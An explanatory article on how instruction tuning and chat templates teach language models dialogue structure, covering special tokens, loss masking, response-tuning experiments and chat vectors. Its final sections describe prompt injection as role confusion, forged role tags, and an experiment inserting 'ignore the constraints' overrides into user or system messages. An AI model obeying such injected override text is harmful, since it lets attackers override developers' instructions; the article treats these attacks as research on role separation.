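# How instruction tuning teaches language models the structure of dialogue, and how firmly they learn it

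## How a conversation becomes text that a model can continue

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. They then use instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations, so that the model answers requests instead of continuing them. Instruction tuning is part of post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. The result is a tuned model, also known as a chat or instruct model, such as those that ChatGPT and Claude run on.

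A conversation has speakers, turns and an order of speaking, and often one party's instructions take priority over another's. The network has no separate input for any of this. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that every causal language model continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it was trained for chat. Developers therefore write the structure of the dialogue into the text as markers and rely on post-training to teach the model what the markers mean. Researchers have since studied how much of that structure models learn, where in the network it is represented, and what happens when the markers are missing or wrong.

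### A base model and a question

Given the string "What is 1+1?", a base model may continue with "What is 2+2?". This is a reasonable guess about the document, because questions follow one another in worksheets and quizzes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives a similar example in which a base model follows a question about the capital of France with questions about Germany and Italy, while a tuned model would reply that the capital is Paris. The book also shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output began correctly with George W. Bush, but nothing marked the end of the answer, and the text went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

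Formatting the same question as a transcript changes the model's prediction. Suppose the string is now the label "User:", the question, a line break and the label "Assistant:". Pretraining text contains interviews, scripts and support logs in which a name and a colon introduce a speech, and the words after the second label usually reply to the words after the first. So the base model is likely to write "2". It is also likely to generate another "User:" label and a new question, since transcripts seldom end after one reply. Whoever runs the model can set the software to cut off the output at that label.

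This method needs no further training, but its labels are ordinary text that anyone can type. If a user pastes in an old chat log, nothing in the string distinguishes the log's turns from those of the current conversation.

### Special tokens and the chat template

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models for European languages with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. A few entries in a vocabulary are special tokens, which are reserved for structure and which ordinary text is not meant to produce. Salamandra's developers set aside 100 entries for later uses and assigned two of them to the markers that open and close a message.

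Those two markers come from ChatML (Chat Markup Language), which OpenAI introduced in 2023. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* shows how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, turns a short ChatML string into numbers. The string contains one user message, "Hello", and the opening of a reply. It becomes seven numbers: 100264 (the marker that opens a message), 882 ("user"), 198 (a line break), 9906 ("Hello"), 100265 (the marker that closes the message), 100264 again (to open the reply) and 78191 ("assistant").

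A role tag in ChatML thus combines a reserved marker with a plain English word. Only the marker is hard to forge, and only while the software keeps it out of user input, which Microsoft tells developers to ensure. OpenAI's description of the format, which edwardzjl copied into *openai's chat markup language* (2023), compares the risk of forged tags to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

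A chat template is a fixed procedure that turns a list of messages, each with a role and some content, into one such string. Open models usually ship theirs as a short program stored with the tokenizer. The template Lambert prints writes a beginning-of-sequence token, then writes each message as an opening marker, the role name, a line break, the content and a closing marker. If user and assistant messages do not alternate, it stops with an error. If the caller wants a reply, it adds the opening of an assistant message at the end, but no content.

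Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, use different markers for the same purpose, and the company's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains each one. In a two-turn example, the user asks "What is 1+1?" and the assistant answers "2". The pieces in each format's column join from top to bottom to form the complete string.

| Part of the string | ChatML | Llama 3 | Counts in the usual training loss? |
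|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | nothing in Microsoft's version | beginning-of-text token | no |
| Role tag, user | opening marker, "user", line break | header-start token, "user", header-end token, two line breaks | no |
| The user's text | What is 1+1? | What is 1+1? | no |
| End-of-turn token, user | closing marker, line break | end-of-turn token | no |
| Role tag, assistant: the opening of the assistant turn | opening marker, "assistant", line break | header-start token, "assistant", header-end token, two line breaks | no |
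| The answer | 2 | 2 | yes |
| End-of-turn token, assistant | closing marker | end-of-turn token | yes |

To get an answer, the software sends the model the conversation up to and including the opening of the assistant turn. The model generates the answer and then the end-of-turn token, and the software stops generating there. The tokens between the user's text and the answer form the template region, which is about five tokens long in either format and is the same whatever the user asked. Hugging Face warns that if the software leaves out the assistant's opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

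### What the training loss covers

In training, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next in the example, at every position. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it is small when the model rated the true token highly. Instruction tuning keeps this loss from pretraining and adds a mask $m_t$, which is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for tokens that do not:

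$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{t} m_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{t} m_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) set the mask to 1 on the assistant's output, including the marker that closes it, and to 0 on everything the user wrote. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), a paper on a small model for Luganda, uses the same mask and, as in the formula above, averages the loss over the tokens where the mask is 1.

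On the ChatML string the sum is short. Suppose the tokenizer cuts "What is 1+1?" into seven tokens. The user's role tag takes three, the question seven, the closing marker and its line break two, and the assistant's role tag three, which makes fifteen tokens with a mask of 0. Two tokens have a mask of 1, the answer and the end-of-turn token:

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid x_1 \ldots x_{15}) + \log p(\text{end of turn} \mid x_1 \ldots x_{16})\big]$$

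If the model gives the answer a made-up probability of 0.9 and the end-of-turn token 0.25, the two terms are 0.11 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 0.75. Nearly all of the loss comes from the low probability of the end-of-turn token, so training on this example would change that prediction most. In the Llama 3 format, two tokens again have a mask of 1, and seventeen have a mask of 0 if the two line breaks make one token.

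A token with a mask of 0 is not a training target, but it stays in the input. The probability of "2" depends on all fifteen earlier tokens, so training still changes how the network uses the question and the role tags. However, the network is not trained to predict the masked tokens, which are the user's role tag, the user's question and the opening of the assistant turn.

Developers differ on which tokens count toward the training loss. Lambert writes that in longer conversations, some count every assistant turn and others only the last. If the user goes on to ask "And 2+2?" and the assistant answers "4", the second approach trains only on "4" and its end-of-turn token, and uses the earlier "2" as context. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish model, describes masking the control tokens along with the user's text. Taken literally, this also removes the end-of-turn token from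 the loss, so the model isn't directly trained on when to stop. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) trains on user messages as well, because it needs a model that can also simulate the user. It also adds new control tokens and gives them double weight in the loss, on the ground that pretraining never covered them.

The conventional weights, 0 for prompt tokens and 1 for response tokens, may not be the best. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) varied the two weights separately from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They tuned five base models on three datasets, for a total of 525 runs. The conventional setting never had the highest average score across five benchmarks, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average.

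The comparison somewhat favors the alternatives because it compares the best of 35 settings with one fixed setting on the same benchmarks. The gain was under 5% in nine of the fifteen model-dataset pairs but above 10% in the other six, which is harder to attribute to selection. Computing the loss only on the prompts also improved instruction following over the base model in many cases. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning and answer quality, but none directly counts errors in roles or turns.

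### Text without the format

Since every example in instruction tuning passes through the template, a tuned model has little or no practice at answering without it. In *Gemma*, the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024) describes a template that marks the start and end of each turn and gives the assistant the role name "model". The team used it in both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning to indicate roles and separate turns. They write that text without the template may still lead to coherent output, but it is "out-of-distribution for the model", meaning unlike its training data, and will very likely give worse results.

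The Gemma Team gives no experiment to support its warning and no figure for how much worse the results would be. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* is stricter, telling users that the Llama 3 format "has to be exactly reproduced for effective use", but it gives no measurement either. Both instructions come from people who know the models well, so they are decent evidence that the format matters but poor evidence of how much. The Gemma Team concedes that a tuned model may stay coherent with no markers at all. The warning is consistent with two explanations for this: the model may be relying on what the base model could already do with plain text, or instruction tuning may have taught it to answer with or without the markers.

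### How the roles grew

According to OpenAI's description of ChatML, preserved by edwardzjl, GPT models had traditionally taken unstructured text. A ChatML message has a header, which at that time held only the speaker's role, either system (for the developer's instructions), user, or assistant. OpenAI hoped that marking the source of each piece of text would help against injected instructions and "eventually solve" the problem.

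Other developers created their own markers. Llama 2, also from 2023, encloses user messages in one pair of instruction tags and the system message in another pair, according to Meta's Llama 2 page in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The assistant's reply has no tag and starts right after the user's closing tag. Hugging Face compares two tuned versions of the same base model, Mistral-7B. One uses instruction tags like these and the other uses a named tag for each speaker, so the same pretrained network can evidently learn either convention.

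Tools added a new kind of speaker to the conversation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that a model that can search the web or run code may write several messages in one turn and send them to different places, so Llama 3's header tokens give both the source and the destination of each message. Meta's *Llama 3.1* lists a fourth role, "ipython", for the output of tools. For Llama 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls this role "tool", but the template still uses "ipython".

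Chat templates later began to handle reasoning as well. Qwen3, an open model family from April 2025, can write out its reasoning between a pair of tags before it answers. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), the template switches reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, and the model continues from there with the answer. The template also deletes the reasoning that came before the user's latest message, so the model receives its earlier turns without the reasoning it originally wrote in them.

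Four months later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) described the harmony format, which has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Each assistant message also belongs to one of three channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for function calls and "final" for text meant for the user. A harmony header can therefore specify a message's author, recipient and intended audience, while a ChatML header specified only the author.

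### Four things to learn

Handling such strings takes four skills, and a model may have some without the others.

The model has to keep track of who is speaking. The role tag identifies the speaker only once, at the start of a message that may run to thousands of tokens. The content can suggest a different speaker, because a user may write like an assistant or paste in one of its old replies.

The model has to end its turn in the right place. The usual loss trains this directly, because the end-of-turn token after each answer has a mask of 1 and so counts toward the loss. Llama 3.1 Base lacked this skill when it gave the right answer, George W. Bush, but then continued on to the calendar for 2009.

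The end of a message doesn't by itself determine whose turn comes next, so Llama 3.1 has two closing tokens. According to Meta, the model generates an end-of-message token when it has called a tool and the output should be returned to it, and an end-of-turn token when it has finished with the user's request. In plain chat, the software always adds the opening of the assistant's turn, so the model doesn't have to predict whose turn is next. The usual mask also leaves that opening out of the loss, so a model could do well in an ordinary chat application without having learned from instruction tuning that an assistant turn follows a user turn.

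Roles also differ in authority. In OpenAI's harmony format, when instructions conflict, system messages take priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. This ranking isn't written in the string, where the tags for system and user differ by one ordinary word, so the model has to learn it from examples.

Two cases suggest how much depends on those examples. In the 2023 text that edwardzjl copied, OpenAI said that it had trained on only a few system messages and that its models were influenced much more by examples in user messages. The *Salamandra Technical Report* describes the opposite problem. Outputs relied too heavily on the system prompt, so the developers added generic system prompts that were not strictly related to the request. Both teams used role tags, which identified the speaker but did not determine how much weight the model gave to each speaker's messages.

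### Looking inside the model

Output alone often cannot settle which of these skills a model has, so researchers also examine the network while it runs.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. Each layer revises the vectors it receives, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The smaller model in the Gemma Team's report has 18 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, and the larger has 28 layers and vectors of 3,072.

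Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for every token it can draw on and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. In chat models of this kind, attention is causal. *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic, states that this means an activation depends only on its own token and those before it. A role tag at the start of a message can therefore affect every token that follows, but the activations on the user's question cannot reflect the assistant tag that comes after it. The template region is the first part of the string that comes after the user's entire message.

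A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Researchers fit a role probe on activations from text whose role tag they know, then test whether it predicts the tag correctly for other text. Success shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. If user and assistant texts in the sample differ in style or position, the probe may be detecting that difference instead.

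Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as the same sentence under a user tag and then under an assistant tag, and copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves toward the first's, the output depends on something in that activation.

Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations as the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction is often the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text. A change in behaviour shows that the direction can influence the output. However, a large $\alpha$ may push the activations to values that no real text would produce, and then the result is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

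## Training experiments: how much of dialogue a model knows before tuning

A base model can often answer a question formatted as a transcript, so part of what a tuned model does must come from pretraining. To estimate how much, researchers leave something out of instruction tuning, such as the instructions themselves, and test how well the resulting model answers.

### Training on answers alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the instructions from a tuning dataset and trained only on the responses, a method they call response tuning. In their ordinary instruction tuning, each example has a user tag, an instruction, an assistant tag, the response and an end-of-sequence token. As usual, the instruction doesn't count toward the loss.

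Response tuning replaces the instruction with an empty string and leaves the rest of the format unchanged, so the assistant tag directly follows the user tag. The model can learn from these examples what answers look like and where they end, but none of them pairs a question with its answer.

The team used LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen pairs, to tune two base models with 7 billion weights each: Meta's Llama 2 and the open model OLMo. They scored the results with AlpacaEval, in which a language model picks the better of two responses to the same instruction, with a correction for length. They compared each model with the same base model tuned on complete pairs, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama 2 won 43.3% of the time, averaged over five training runs, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. The figures for OLMo were 43.7% and 4.7%.

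Some developers mix instruction data into pretraining, which gives the base model a form of instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues had no guarantee that Llama 2 was free of such data. Their OLMo runs help rule this out as the cause, because OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any. The near-identical results suggest that ordinary web text, which contains many questions followed by answers, is enough.

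The responses might also reveal some instructions, since a response can open by restating the question. GPT-4 found 99 such openings among the 1,030 responses and rewrote them. Response-tuned OLMo then won 43.3% of comparisons against a model tuned on instructions paired with the rewritten responses, though the standard deviation between runs rose from 1.7 to 5.3 points.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the user tag as well. Their training text consisted of the assistant tag and a response, so the user tag never appeared during tuning. They tuned four base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2) on the responses from three datasets. Human raters judged 84% of the responses from the smaller Gemma acceptable and 90% of those from the larger one. The smaller Gemma won 37.6% of comparisons against models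 tuned on complete pairs, and the larger won 40.0%. These results are close to those of Hewitt and colleagues, even though the base models were different and the user tag was missing from training.

Training on complete instruction-response pairs still helped models meet exact requirements. On a benchmark that splits each request into separate conditions, Llama 3.1 met 77% of them after ordinary tuning and 69% after response tuning, and the larger Gemma met 79% and 74%. One request was for physics questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and used commas instead.

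An and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn when to refuse from responses alone. They mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into sets of 1,000 responses, leaving out the unsafe requests that had prompted them. The tuned models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on complete pairs, although they needed more examples to do so. They wrongly refused harmless requests about as often as the models trained on pairs did. Since no training example linked a refusal to a request, the models must have drawn on pretraining to tell which requests to refuse.

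The effect also appears without changing the weights. When An and colleagues put a few sample responses into the prompt of an untuned base model, it scored about as well as when the prompt also contained the matching instructions.

### A ranking that exists before tuning

A base model rarely gives an answer, even if it can already match questions with their answers. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this is because it ranks the right answer above other answers but below some other kind of text.

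Here is how this could work, using made-up numbers. Suppose the prompt is a request for a tiramisu recipe. The base model gives a good recipe a probability of one in a million, an essay on tax law one in a billion, and another request, for a cake recipe, one in ten, so it is 100,000 times more likely to write another request than the tiramisu recipe. Now suppose response tuning makes every answer-like text 500,000 times more likely. The probability of the recipe rises to 0.5 and that of the essay only to 0.0005. The model now writes a good recipe half the time, even though the tuning did nothing to connect tiramisu with its recipe.

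To test the idea, the team used instruction-response pairs from another dataset to measure how often a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction. A model that ignored the instruction would be right half the time. Base Llama 2 was right 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

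Instruction tuning therefore didn't improve this kind of matching. The test is coarse, though. A random alternative is usually about another subject, so a model could pass by checking whether the question and answer share a topic. The test doesn't measure the finer matching that An and colleagues found to be weaker without pairs.

### Tags without meaning

The words "user" and "assistant" could explain part of the result, since models trained on transcripts associate them with helpful exchanges. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the Llama 2 experiment with the letters A and B in the tags. Response tuning won 41.8% of comparisons, compared with 43.3% with the original tags. The words may help a little, but they can't account for most of the rise from the base model's 2.4%.

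The team describes this as exactly the original experiment with new tags, which implies that the comparison model also used A and B. If so, the 41.8% shows that response tuning does about as well as ordinary tuning under either set of labels. It doesn't show that a model tuned with A and B answers as well as one tuned with the usual names, because the paper doesn't compare the two directly.

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) had found something similar for classification. Models learned a task from a few examples just as fast when the wording around the examples was irrelevant as when it described the task correctly. Templates with no wording did far worse on average. In both cases the model could use an arbitrary frame around the text, as long as there was one.

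### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still exposes the model to a broad range of good answers. To test whether that range is necessary, Hewitt and colleagues trained on one kind of task at a time: short Python programs, school mathematics problems, poems, recipes or chess games. They kept both the inputs and the outputs in the training data and ran the same general test. The table gives win rates against a model with ordinary instruction tuning.

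| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Broad responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems would write an ordinary prose answer when asked how the US states got their names. But the training task still left traces. The model trained on mathematics used the notation of its training data on similar problems. It answered many unrelated questions normally but then added four hash signs and a number, which is how solutions in that dataset end.

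The chess-tuned models were the exception and answered almost everything with a list of moves, including the question about the states. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is because chess openings are so predictable. Most games begin with one of very few moves, so training can make that first move nearly certain after any assistant tag. Once the model has written it, the most likely continuation is the rest of a game. The first words of a poem or a program vary more, so the question can still influence the answer.

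This failure complicates the idea that tuning merely releases an existing ability to answer. All five datasets used the same tags and ended each response the same way, so practice with the format was not enough on its own. The training also had to leave ordinary answers likely enough for the model to select one using what it knew before tuning.

### Three rules in place of training

If such different kinds of training all produce answers, the change they make may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing the change by hand. They left the weights of Llama 2 alone and adjusted its probabilities at each step with three rules:

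- The end-of-sequence token gets a score of $15n/250$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response so far.
- Fifteen tokens get fixed scores. For example, the left angle bracket that begins a tag gets −4, "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, while line breaks and some formatting marks get +1.
- Every token that the response already contains gets −1.5.

If $r(w,x)$ is the total score of token $w$ after the text $x$, the new probability is

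$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{\sum_{w'} p_{\text{base}}(w' \mid x)\, e^{r(w',x)}}$$

A score of 0 leaves a token's weight unchanged, a score of −4 divides it by about 55, and a score of +3 multiplies it by about 20. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose a base model is asked "Who wrote Hamlet?" and, in this invented example, starts its response with "I" (as in "I don't know") with probability 0.50, a left angle bracket (the start of another tag) with probability 0.30, and "William" with probability 0.20. The rules multiply the probability of "I" by 0.0067 and that of the bracket by 0.018. They leave "William" at 0.20, which becomes 0.96 after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

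Fifty tokens later, the response includes Shakespeare's name and a few facts. The score for ending is now 15 × 50 / 250 = 3.

| Next token | Base probability | Score | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The", already in the response | 0.50 | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.112 | 0.09 |
| Left angle bracket, opening a new tag | 0.30 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| "It", not yet in the response | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.12 |
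| End of sequence | 0.05 | +3 | 20.1 | 1.004 | 0.79 |

The team always chose the most likely token, so the base model alone would write "The" and continue, perhaps with another question and answer, whereas the adapted model stops. Without the ending rule, the end-of-sequence token would have a probability of only 0.16, and "It" would be the most likely token at 0.47.

Early in a response, the rule rarely cuts off a sentence, because it multiplies the base model's own probability of ending the response at that point. If the probability of ending in mid-sentence is one in a million, multiplying it by 20 makes almost no difference. But by 200 tokens the factor is about 160,000, and hardly any response will last much longer.

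With all three rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned counterpart. It won 16.3% without the fixed scores, 14.3% without the penalty on repetition and 10.4% without the ending rule. The ending rule contributed most, and the penalty on tag characters also discourages extra turns. Much of the base model's poor performance therefore seems to come from what it writes before or after an answer.

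In the published code, the third rule's penalty begins after the user tag, so it covers the words of the question as well as those of the response. This also discourages the model from repeating or rewording the question. But none of the rules specifies what a good answer to any question would be, so that knowledge must come from the base model.

The adapter is far from a replacement for tuning. Its win rate matches that of the best narrow-task training on Llama 2 but is well short of the 43.3% for response tuning. The team chose the adapter's scores by hand, using 56 practice instructions, and tested it on only one model. They consider only one of the three sample outputs they print a really good answer.

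### What a single exchange leaves untested

In all these comparisons, the model receives one instruction and writes one response, and the software has already opened the assistant's turn. A model can therefore do well without keeping track of speakers over several turns. The tests would not detect a model that, in a longer conversation, mistook its own earlier reply for something the user had said.

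The results also don't show that a base model gives a user's words a special status. It may treat whatever comes before the assistant tag as a text to respond to. A test of role separation would have to put the same sentence under different tags, or have a system message conflict with a user message, and neither response-tuning study did this. The refusal experiment didn't test role separation either, because its models had to recognize the content of a request, not its source.

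Response tuning does teach a model to end its turn. Each of the 1,030 responses Hewitt and colleagues used ended with the end-of-sequence token, so their model was trained directly to stop. Their results support the view that models learn to connect questions with answers during pretraining, but give no comparable evidence that they also learn reliable turn boundaries then. The large effect of the ending rule suggests that Llama 2 had not learned them from pretraining.

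### Base models given a template

The tags in the experiments by Hewitt and colleagues were strings of ordinary characters, so a penalty on the left angle bracket could suppress them. All of those characters appear in a base model's pretraining data. But if a special token never appears in that data, the model cannot learn its meaning during pretraining, and the token's vector may stay close to its arbitrary starting values.

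In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The base model produced "token-level gibberish" when prompted in the chat format, so they gave it plain text instead. They infer that the chat format comes from post-training and is not a property of the underlying weights.

The observation is a methodological note in a paper on another subject, with no count of failures or sample of the output. It concerns one small model, so it doesn't show what base models in general do with a template. That depends on the pretraining data, and some developers deliberately include chat markers in it.

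Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a base model that had already seen parts of its chat template before tuning. The Japanese company reserved a token as a separator for the template and used the same token in pretraining to format varied data, including questions and answers. Some of that data also carried the role names "input" and "output", which the chat template later reused. The report credits this stage with giving the model "certain chat capabilities" and a smooth transition to post-training, but it doesn't measure those capabilities before tuning.

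*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six base models on 500 competition math problems in three formats: the bare question, a plain-text conversation between "User" and "Assistant", and a template with ChatML markers. GPT-4o-mini classified each output as an attempt to answer the question or a continuation of the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models attempted an answer more often with the plain-text conversation than with the bare question. The Qwen2.5 models did so most often with the bare question, which they attempted to answer every time.

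The team then measured how many problems two of the Qwen models solved, averaging over five benchmarks.

| Format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Plain-text conversation | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| ChatML template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Bare question | 33.1% | 38.2% |

With ChatML markers, these base models lost some accuracy but were far from producing gibberish. The plain-text conversation, which contains no special tokens, reduced accuracy much more. A failure on a templated prompt is therefore weak evidence that special tokens caused it, because the surrounding words and instructions can matter more. The score of zero may also overstate the harm, since the grading program marks an answer wrong if it doesn't recognize the format.

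Liu and colleagues suggest that the bare-question result comes from Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data, which included question-answer pairs from a chat model and may have joined each question directly to its answer without a template. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the instruction following of Qwen2.5 base models to extensive synthetic data in pretraining. If this is right, these are not true base models, and experiments on them will overstate how much dialogue a model can learn from ordinary text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which answered bare questions least often, is probably a better guide.

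The damage from an unfamiliar template was also easy to repair. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and given a suitable set of questions, it reached about 40% accuracy from any of the three starting formats. They conclude that the template had suppressed an ability that the training then restored. This fits the findings on response tuning, though here too each problem was a single exchange.

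### Adding the tuned-minus-base difference

If tuning makes a fairly simple change to what a model can already do, it may be possible to move that change from one model to another. *Chat Vector* (2023) proposes a way to do this by arithmetic. It subtracts the weights of a base model from those of its tuned version and adds the difference, the chat vector, to a copy of the base model that has had further pretraining in another language:

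$$\tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{continued}} + \tau$$

*Chat Vector* subtracts the weights of the Llama 2 base model from those of its chat version, then adds the difference, called the chat vector, to a copy of the base model further pretrained on text in a new language. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 in the chat version, its entry in the chat vector is 0.03. If further pretraining on Chinese text has moved that weight to 0.44, the new model gets 0.47. *Chat Vector* reports that the resulting model follows instructions in the new language, though this step uses no chat data in that language.

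Later papers have extended the method. *EstLLM* (2026) multiplies the vector by an adjustable factor before adding it to a model further trained on Estonian, and *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) uses the same subtraction to transfer reasoning.

*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) relates the chat vector to a model's predictions. For a small change in weights, the change in a token's log probability is approximately the inner product of the chat vector with a gradient:

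$$\log p_{\text{tuned}}(w \mid x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x) \approx \tau \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)$$

The three-rule adapter sets the left-hand side by hand to the score $r(w,x)$ plus a constant that is the same for every token. A chat vector supplies such a score for every token in every context, so it can encode far more than a preference for stopping and for certain words.

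A chat vector still works after the base model has changed, which suggests that post-training can make a model answer without rebuilding its knowledge of a language. But the vector contains everything that post-training altered, including tone, refusals and template handling, so a successful transfer doesn't show how much of the vector concerns roles and turns.

### Copying the weights of special tokens

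Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, isolated one part of that change, the weights of the template's special tokens. Their method, ElChat, starts from a tuned model and needs no base model. It adds new vocabulary for the target language and continues pretraining on ordinary documents, without the chat template. This improves the model's ability in the target language but harms its chat abilities. ElChat then restores them by blending the adapted model's layers with those of the original and copying the special tokens' weights from the original.

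Each special token has its own input vector, which represents the token when it appears in the text, and its own output vector, which helps determine how likely the model is to generate it. Together, these vectors make up a tiny fraction of the model's weights.

The team tested both steps on Llama 3.1 8B, adapted separately to seven languages. The benchmarks were IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions; GSM8K, which contains English math problems; MGSM, a translated version of GSM8K, used here in Bengali and Telugu; and MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations, here out of 5.

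| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MGSM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElChat | 47% | 58% | 46% | 2.92 |
| Without copying special-token weights | 39% | 37% | 32% | 2.65 |
| Without blending the layers | 34% | 40% | 37% | 2.53 |
| Chat vector | 38% | 33% | 27% | 3.04 |

Leaving out the copied weights lowered scores by 21 points on GSM8K and 14 on MGSM, more than leaving out the blend of entire layers did. On IFEval and MT-Bench, the blend mattered more. The drop on MT-Bench was about as large as the variation between languages, so that result is less certain.

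The pattern may arise because Yamaguchi and colleagues presented the worked examples in both mathematics tests as earlier turns of a conversation. The template's markers therefore occurred many times in each prompt, so damage to them would do the most harm in these tests. The team didn't test the same examples as one long message, which would have shown whether the number of turns was responsible.

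The experiment also copied all the special tokens at once, so it can't separate their effect on marking roles from their effect on ending turns. If the markers never occur in the new documents, their input vectors receive no training signal, so copying them back changes nothing. Their output vectors do change, because at every position training raises the probability of some other token and lowers the markers' probabilities. Copying would then mainly restore the model's ability to generate the end-of-turn token. Consistent with this, when ElChat translated into English with Qwen2.5, it stopped after about as many tokens as the original chat model.

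## Training experiments: which signals a model learns to use as the mark of a role

A tuned model can generate its special tokens correctly without using them to tell speakers apart. In ordinary conversations, the role tag is one of several cues that indicate the same speaker. The system message also comes first and sets a task, while the user's message comes later and supplies a question or some material. Writing style differs between roles too, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models also rely on it.

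Suppose a system message asks the model to list the verbs in whatever the user writes, and the user writes "Translate this sentence." The right output is "Translate". A model could produce it by following the text under the system tag, by following whichever request comes first, or by treating verb-listing requests as instructions and translation requests as text to process. All three rules give the same output and the same loss, so this example can't teach the model to use the tag rather than the other signals. The rules give different outputs only on less usual inputs.

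| Input | Model follows the tag | Model follows what comes first | Model follows the kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | lists the verbs | lists the verbs | lists the verbs |
| Contents of the two messages swapped | translates | translates | lists the verbs |
| General remarks placed before the system task | lists the verbs | follows the remarks, and may then translate | lists the verbs |

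### Recognizing an attack instead of a role

Developers often teach a model to rank roles by training it to ignore attacks in which the user tries to override the system message. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, point out that these attacks appear in the user's message in both training and testing. A model could therefore score well by recognizing the wording of an attack, regardless of which role's message contains it.

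They checked this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, which they tuned on attack data of this kind. Each system message described an assistant for a field such as finance or law and gave the exact words for refusing certain requests. The user then made such a request. The team added a sentence to either the user's message or the system message telling the model to ignore the constraints. A model that ranks roles should keep refusing when the override is in the user's message and comply more often when it is in the system message, which has higher authority.

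Before the extra tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the override was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. Afterwards, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2% respectively. The rate for user messages was already at its maximum, and the tuning removed nearly all of the model's sensitivity to the role.

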